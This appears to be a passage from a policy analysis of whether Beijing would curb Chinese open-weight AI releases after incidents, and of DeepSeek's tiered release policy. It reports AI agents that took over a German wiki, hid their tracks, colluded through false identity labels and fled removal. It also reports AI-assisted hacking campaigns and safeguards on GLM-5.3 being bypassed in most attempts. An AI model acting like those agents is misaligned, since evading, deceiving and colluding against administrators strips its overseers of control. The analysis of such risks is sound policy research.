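These cases show how hard it can be to blame an attack on open weights. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike found the hacker behind the South Korean attacks had used ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude. The tool was Chinese and the suspect probably lived in China, but the model was American and closed, so no Chinese restriction on weights would have stopped that attack.

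CrowdStrike was able to trace the China-linked group Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek because the group's control server intermittently exposed its files, including transcripts of what the AI agents had done, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). More careful attackers would not have left this evidence. Knowing that the group used DeepSeek doesn't tell us whether it downloaded the weights or paid for DeepSeek's API. If it used the API, keeping the weights closed would have made no difference.

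Beijing also has a reason not to act on such attacks, because some of the attackers may work for the Chinese state. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported in August that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The researchers, from the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, said the groups liked DeepSeek for its performance, low cost and fairly weak restrictions on hacking, according to BigGo Finance (2026). Beijing is very unlikely to restrict a model's release to stop its own hackers, who could get a private copy anyway.

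#### How Beijing reacted

The Chinese government did not publicly treat the attacks as a problem with open models. When asked about the South Korean banks on 8 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China opposes and combats hacking. Eight days later, the Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls, which AsiaOne described as partly intended to prevent misuse such as software that writes and modifies malware by itself. That example closely resembles the danger from AI hacking tools, but officials had been discussing controls since the summer, and the draft still offered open-source releases a simplified licence. Chinese companies continued to publish weights after the attacks, including those of a new Qwen model in early December.

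The attacks were a mild test of whether Beijing would act. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also pointed to cheap models rather than the most capable ones, so a rule that withheld only China's strongest models would have done little to prevent the attacks. Beijing's inaction is good evidence that data theft from foreign companies is not enough to change its policy, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to an attack that cut off a country's electricity or killed people.

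ARTEX's own history may also discourage officials from closing models in response to an attack. The developer withdrew the tool on 8 October because of the misuse, but Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, interviewed several people who were still distributing it in November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that a search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. These figures show that the withdrawal did not stop the tool's spread. They do not show that attacks increased at the same rate, because some of the panels belonged to researchers, whom the publicity may have attracted. A large model would probably spread less easily, because it is harder to copy and run.

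### A laboratory demonstration of a biological threat

In the third case, before anyone had been hurt, a research team might show that a model could help people without specialist training complete the difficult steps in making a dangerous pathogen. The team might use a harmless substitute in the test. The potential victims of such a pathogen would include people in China.

A laboratory demonstration that a model is dangerous seems the incident most likely to lead directly to a safety restriction, although a real attack would cause far more alarm. The researchers would know which model they had used, and others could repeat the experiment. Officials would not have to wait for a disputed investigation or admit that a Chinese model had already caused a disaster. If the model was still unpublished, they could prevent all the risk its release would add by withholding the weights.

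The Ministry of State Security already warns that people can use AI to create weapons, according to Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts. If a demonstration showed that a model could help someone do this, officials could still require better safeguards instead of withholding the model. Filtering the training data would be more attractive if the demonstration depended on a few specific facts that a company could leave out. If the model worked out the missing steps from ordinary biology, filtering would be less useful, and officials would have a better reason to withhold the model.

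Who did the experiment would also matter. If an American company announced that a Chinese competitor's model was too dangerous to release, Chinese officials might suspect a commercial motive. They would find it harder to dismiss the same result from a Chinese institute, which could report it privately and give them time to act before the release.

### Loss of control in any country

A loss-of-control event involving a closed US model could still influence policy in Beijing. The Ministry of State Security publicised one such case in September 2026. DoNews' *国安部披露AI智能体劫持网站事件* (2026), an automatically generated summary, says that AI agents linked to OpenAI took over a German wiki in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages there. The agents used false identity labels to recognise one another, exchanged ways to get around security limits and hide their tracks, and moved elsewhere together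 when administrators tried to remove them.

The immediate victims were the people who ran and used the site. The Chinese ministry apparently found the link to OpenAI's agents clear enough to criticise the company concerned, which it said had known about the abnormal behaviour for weeks without giving a timely warning. The ministry advised users to be careful about what they authorise an agent to do, set strict permissions and deal quickly with agents that exceed them. The state news agency 中新网 also carried the story in *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026).

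Rules for agents were a natural response, because the danger came from what the agents could do on the internet. Closing Chinese weights would not have stopped agents that ran on an American company's model. But the case is also a reason to keep a model closed, since a provider that notices such behaviour in time can switch off the model for everyone.

AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported the view that AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's biggest concerns. That concern would probably lead first to stricter rules on agents in China. Officials would restrict the release of weights only if an incident suggested that the model itself was prone to escape control and that ordinary users could not contain it. Investigators might find it hard to tell whether the fault lay with the model, a badly designed agent, or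 an operator who had granted too much access.

### How Beijing has treated other dangerous publications

China has faced similar choices about software flaws and gene editing. The government's actions in those fields are better evidence of its habits than its general statements on AI, though neither field is a close match for model weights.

#### Software vulnerabilities

In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on software vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally may not publish details of a flaw before a fix is available, and may not share an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. The rules also forbid publishing tools made specifically for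 exploiting flaws to cause harm. That ban might cover ARTEX, though its developer could argue that it was a tool for testing defences.

The rules suggest that Beijing is willing to control the publication of dangerous technical knowledge and wants to learn of it before foreigners do. Since October 2026, the duty to register technology exports has given officials similar advance notice of model releases.

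Delaying a model's release is not comparable to delaying the publication of a software flaw, because the flaw can be repaired. Once users have installed the fix, publishing the details does little harm, so a delay of a few weeks can solve most of the problem. A model can still find new flaws after the old ones are repaired. Delaying its release could give defenders time to use it on their own systems first, but attackers would eventually get it too.

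The Log4j case shows how the government enforces its expectation that companies tell it about security flaws. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in an enormous number of programs, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. China's industry ministry heard about the flaw only in December, from somebody else. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from its partnership for sharing information on cyber threats.

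Alibaba Cloud's penalty was quick and fairly mild, and it needed no new law. Officials could respond in much the same way if a company published a dangerous model without warning them, and other companies would take it as a warning. But Alibaba Cloud was punished for failing to tell the ministry in time. It had not released anything dangerous to the public, and reporting the flaw to Apache was the normal way to get it fixed. The penalty is therefore good evidence that Beijing wants early notice, but not that it would refuse permission to publish.

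#### Gene editing

The gene-editing case is a better example of an incident that led to a prohibition. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. Within days the science ministry ordered the people involved to stop, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. An amendment to the criminal law, in force from March 2021, made implanting gene-edited human embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

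Beijing stopped the gene-editing work almost at once but took more than two years to complete the criminal ban. It left most gene-editing research legal. If officials followed this pattern after an AI incident, they would call the companies within days, stop a narrow class of releases and write the formal rule much later. That would fit a tiered scheme better than a general ban on open weights.

However, He Jiankui had acted against existing ethical guidelines, and the government could punish him without giving up anything it valued. A company that publishes model weights is doing what the State Council encourages. Open models also bring China at least some customers and diplomatic influence, which edited babies did not. A ban on implanting edited embryos works because every new case needs a doctor and a clinic, but once a company publishes a model, people can use it without the company's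 further involvement.

### Blame and denial

The response to He's experiment also shows that foreign condemnation can matter to Beijing when the facts are clear. Webster thinks a cyber catastrophe could lead to recriminations like those over Covid. These would damage the reputation China hopes to gain from giving its models away, and might persuade foreign governments to exclude all of those models, including the harmless ones.

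But officials could deny responsibility, often plausibly, because the attackers might have used several models or altered one beyond recognition. Even if everyone agreed that the model was Chinese, Beijing could blame the person who used it, much as ARTEX's developer disclaimed responsibility for other people's crimes. Denial would be easiest after an attack abroad, when the investigators are likely to be foreign companies whose findings Beijing can reject. It would be much harder after an attack inside China or a laboratory result that anyone could repeat.

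Beijing could publicly deny that a Chinese model had anything to do with an attack while quietly telling companies to keep the next model closed. It responded to Covid in a similar way. In February 2020, China's legislature banned the trade in most land-dwelling wild animals for food, and in the following months Chinese officials questioned whether the virus had come from China. A public denial would therefore be poor evidence that releases would continue unchanged.

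Foreign pressure could also delay a restriction. If Washington demanded that China close its models after an attack, Chinese officials might not want to appear to give in. They would find it easier to act if they received the evidence privately, which is one possible use for a new channel between the two governments.

### The incident channel with the United States

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

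Neither the White House's announcement nor the Chinese government's defined an AI incident or promised any particular response to one. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese government called it "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described the earlier proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, and named mistrust as one of the obstacles. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, where confusion about who launched a cyberattack could be especially dangerous.

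An American agency could still use the channel to pass on evidence about a Chinese model without accusing China in public. Beijing could also learn sooner about dangerous behaviour in American models, which are usually some months ahead of Chinese ones. The Ministry of State Security complained that the warning over the German wiki came late, which suggests that it would value this. But the channel is for incidents, so officials would often use it only after the model involved had been released.

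If the American and Chinese governments agreed to withhold models above a certain level of danger, Beijing would have less reason to fear that American open models would replace Chinese ones. Withholding a Chinese model would also reduce the risk more, because attackers would have fewer alternatives. Chinese officials could present the decision as international cooperation instead of an admission that Chinese technology was unsafe.

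Each side could easily check part of such a promise, because public releases are visible. It would be much harder to agree on which models were dangerous enough to withhold, since each government would have to trust the other's tests or reveal its own. The bargain would also be unequal, because the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. China would give up more releases, and American companies would lose some of their cheapest competition. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or a promise not to exclude its other open models.

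## Whether companies would hold back before the state does

Officials would not need to stop a dangerous release if the developer had already decided against it. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from its models, and set conditions for releasing the weights of its strongest models. In August, Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. Neither company said it was acting on a government order.

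### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek promises to test each model in four risk areas before release: cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), the company defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. The category includes models that copy themselves, deceive people, seek power or build other AI systems on their own.

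In each area, the testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The last answer depends on how people get the model, because the online service's filters don't come with the weights. DeepSeek therefore approves the online service and the release of weights separately, and it turns the filters off when testing every model whose weights it plans to publish.

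To set a level, DeepSeek compares the model in each risk area with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models. It ignores overall rank because a mediocre model could still be unusually good at hacking.

| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the ordinary safety assessment |
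| **L2** | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the best controlled-access model | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| **L3** | At or above the best controlled-access model | The same approval, and a documented safety margin below the red line |

A red line marks a risk the company considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is how far the risk remaining after safeguards falls below that line. At L3, the company keeps the weights closed unless the analysis finds such a margin. A model can have different levels in different areas, such as chemistry and hacking, but the strictest level presumably applies to the release, because publishing the weights makes the model's capabilities in every area available.

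程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that at L2, DeepSeek must also favor safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable at any level, the company will not go ahead. According to 凤凰网, it could then pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that they come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts "when necessary". Some of these people will have worked on the model or will want to sell it. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, but this protects only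 the test results, not the committee's vote.

The L3 exception gives the committee the most discretion. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. An outsider could see that DeepSeek had published an L3 model but could not check whether the safety margin was real.

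DeepSeek does promise a model card with every release, naming the risk areas it assessed and summarising the results and the reasons for its decision. That would be an improvement for the company, which scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* for disclosing how it acquired its training data. DeepSeek had previously described a simpler practice of releasing all its models' weights under the MIT licence.

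DeepSeek's current flagship would probably not need the committee's approval. A week before the policy came out, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area tested. That would make it L1 in every area, although Concordia warned that its safeguards are easier to bypass, which could still create risks, especially for people who run it without filters. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, but it agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings.

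### How the levels move

Suppose testers score hacking ability from 0 to 100. The best open model scores 60, the best closed one scores 80, and DeepSeek has an unpublished model that scores 70. That model is L2, so DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval before publishing it. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model becomes L1, and DeepSeek may publish it after an ordinary assessment, even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

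Better closed models also loosen the standard, as the last two rows of this table show. All the scores are invented.

| Situation | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the rival's release** | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| **After the rival's release** | 75 | 80 | 70 | L1 |
| **A stronger DeepSeek model** | 60 | 80 | 85 | L3 |
| **The same model after a closed competitor improves** | 60 | 90 | 85 | L2 |

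The argument for a moving standard is that it measures marginal risk. An attacker who can already download a model that scores 75 gains little from one that scores 70. If DeepSeek withheld its model anyway, it would lose users without protecting many people. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

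This defence works fairly well for the boundary between L1 and L2, but a score for ability leaves out the cost of running the model. If the rival's model needs a rack of expensive servers and DeepSeek's weaker model runs on a single graphics card, DeepSeek's could give many more people access to hacking tools. DeepSeek's assessors could take this into account, although the level itself would not reflect it.

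The defence is much weaker for the boundary between L2 and L3. When an American company improves a closed model from 80 to 90, attackers still can't download it, so the harm they could do with DeepSeek's model at 85 hardly changes. A closed model's head start does give defenders time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used the company's restricted Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Software companies can fix such flaws before an equally capable open model arrives. This is a good argument for relaxing the standard on hacking after some delay, but not the standard on biological weapons.

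Another problem is that small improvements can add up. Four releases, each scoring four points higher than the last, would take the best open model from 60 to 76 without any of them reaching L3, even if closed models did not improve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to review periodically whether such increases mean the threshold for release should change.

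DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. Its assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, 程 reports, and the red line is not supposed to move when competitors release models. But L1 models don't need a red-line analysis. If a rival had already published a model beyond the red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1, and only the ordinary assessment could catch it.

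The moving standard also makes DeepSeek's caution depend on that of other companies. If DeepSeek withheld a model and Moonshot published a better one a month later, DeepSeek would have much less reason to keep its own closed. In practice, the developer most willing to publish would set the standard for everyone who used these levels, whether or not it was Chinese.

### Earlier frameworks and commitments

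DeepSeek adapted much of its policy from work by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The two organizations published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt. In the framework, "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on a model's development or release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as a biological red line.

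The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports the laboratory's 2025 tests of models against these lines. None crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow lines for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion. The hacking result is now out of date because open models became much better at hacking in 2026.

Concordia and the laboratory revised the framework in July 2026, and DeepSeek refers to that version's categories of red lines. In November, Tse and colleagues at Concordia and Z.ai published a companion for open weights, which sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release and a red zone where release stops. This circle's influence is easy to see in DeepSeek's list of the benefits of openness, from faster academic research to less dependence on "any single point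 of failure", which follows the companion's list almost phrase for phrase.

Tse and colleagues are stricter than DeepSeek in one important respect. They start from the harm a model could do and argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because more people can misuse and modify it. Their threshold can move too, since developers may take society's defences into account, but a competitor's release would not automatically lower a model's category.

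They also want developers to attack their own weights before release, such as by retraining the model for harmful tasks. DeepSeek's test with the filters off is less demanding if it leaves the model's refusal training intact, since a criminal could remove that training too. The accounts by 程, 赵 and 刘 do not mention a retraining test, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek measures what a determined attacker could get out of the weights or only what an ordinary user would find.

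DeepSeek's policy, however, also covers loss of control, which the company tests for in every model. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, although they would add it if such evidence appeared. DeepSeek's choice seems safer, since the company could not shut down a misbehaving model on other people's servers.

Earlier industry promises were much vaguer about release, and a company could keep all of them and still publish any model. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about the models' limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Chinese companies were publishing models close to the frontier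 by then, and that concern about risk was growing with the models' capabilities. A later version of the commitments asked signatories to "strengthen the assessment of risks" from misuse in frontier fields.

Z.ai had promised more on paper. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, under its Chinese name Zhipu, it joined Western companies in pledging to define what level of risk is intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The open-weight framework it wrote with Concordia, published two and a half years later, makes recommendations to developers in general. DeepSeek's policy is more useful as a commitment than the framework because it sets out what DeepSeek itself will do.

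### What Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba did with their strongest models

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese company holding back weights on safety grounds. When it announced the model on 14 August, Z.ai said that the model's ability to find security flaws had grown more than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the weights. It missed the release date it had given and published the weights on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

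During the delay, Z.ai widened access in stages and released the weights last. Tse and colleagues, who include three Z.ai employees, write that vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before the company offered it more widely and through an API. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that a Concordia researcher knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds.

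The delay gave Z.ai's partners two useful weeks to find and repair flaws before attackers could also use the model, but it seems to have done little to make the weights themselves safer. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous, but the result is unsurprising for a model that anyone can run without filters.

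DeepSeek's levels would have made it harder for Z.ai to release GLM-5.3. The model roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, so it would be L3 on the first measure and L2 on the second. DeepSeek has not explained publicly how it would combine such results. If L3 applied, Z.ai would have needed a documented safety margin as well as a committee's approval.

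Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have counted as L2 for hacking in July, since it was better at it than any earlier open model but worse than the leading American models. Moonshot waited eleven days to publish the weights. It apparently gave no safety reason for the wait, since a month later the Concordia researcher called Z.ai's delay the first of its kind. Moonshot may still have reviewed the model privately.

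Commercial motives explain Alibaba's changes of mind over its largest Qwen models better than safety concerns do. But a company could adapt for safety the method Alibaba used with Qwen3.8-Max, which was to keep some features for paying customers. It could publish a version without a dangerous capability and keep the full model on its own servers. DeepSeek's policy includes this as one of its options.

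### Anticipating regulation, or taking its place

DeepSeek published its policy less than three weeks after comments closed on the draft export controls, but the reporters who covered the policy mention no official request for it. DeepSeek might have expected new rules, responded to private pressure, or had reasons of its own.

Some features of DeepSeek's approach fit existing Chinese rules. Since December 2023, institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up an ethics committee with at least seven members, the same minimum as for DeepSeek's committee. The rules also require members from outside the institution, while DeepSeek talks about inviting outside experts when it needs them. Under the standards committee's latest safety framework, open-source developers should disclose risks and define prohibited uses, and DeepSeek promises to do both through its model cards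 and licence terms.

The policy could also influence future rules. If officials wanted to replace the export draft's tests of size, computing and rank with a test based on danger, they could use DeepSeek's existing levels. A company that expects regulation has good reason to get its own method adopted, especially if that method lets it publish whatever a competitor has already matched.

There is less evidence of official pressure. Z.ai was among the companies that met the ministry in early summer to discuss limits on advanced models, and it delayed GLM-5.3 soon afterwards. Officials may have encouraged the delay, but if they had strongly opposed the release, Z.ai would be unlikely to have published the weights two weeks later.

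Official caution can also make companies say less about risk. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly assessed its models' dangers without publishing the results. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao attribute this kind of secrecy to Beijing's cautious approach. Fourteen months later DeepSeek commissioned an evaluation, and Concordia published the results, which showed that attacks on the model's safeguards cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Officials had presumably become more comfortable with companies discussing such risks in public.

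DeepSeek may also have had European rules in mind. "Systemic risk" is a legal term in the European Union's AI Act, and the EU's code of practice for the most capable models names nearly the same four areas as DeepSeek's document, adding nuclear and radiological weapons to the chemical and biological ones. Tse and colleagues note that openly licensed models with systemic risk still come under the code's requirements for evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The code also provides for companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks, and DeepSeek called its document a summary. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, though DeepSeek could have picked up the European terms from Concordia. If European rules were the main reason for DeepSeek's policy, the policy would reveal little about what Beijing wants.

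Whatever its origin, the policy is convenient for the Chinese government. If companies voluntarily withhold their most dangerous models, officials get much of what a tiered scheme would provide without a new law or a public retreat from openness. But relying on this would be risky. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek can rewrite its policy at any time. Officials would also need the other leading developers to follow similar rules, because a release by one of them relaxes the standard for DeepSeek.

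A policy like DeepSeek's could also make government intervention harder to detect. If the ministry told DeepSeek to keep a model closed, the company could attribute the decision to its own L3 review. Foreign observers would see a responsible developer following its published rules, and the records needed to tell the difference would be in DeepSeek's internal files.
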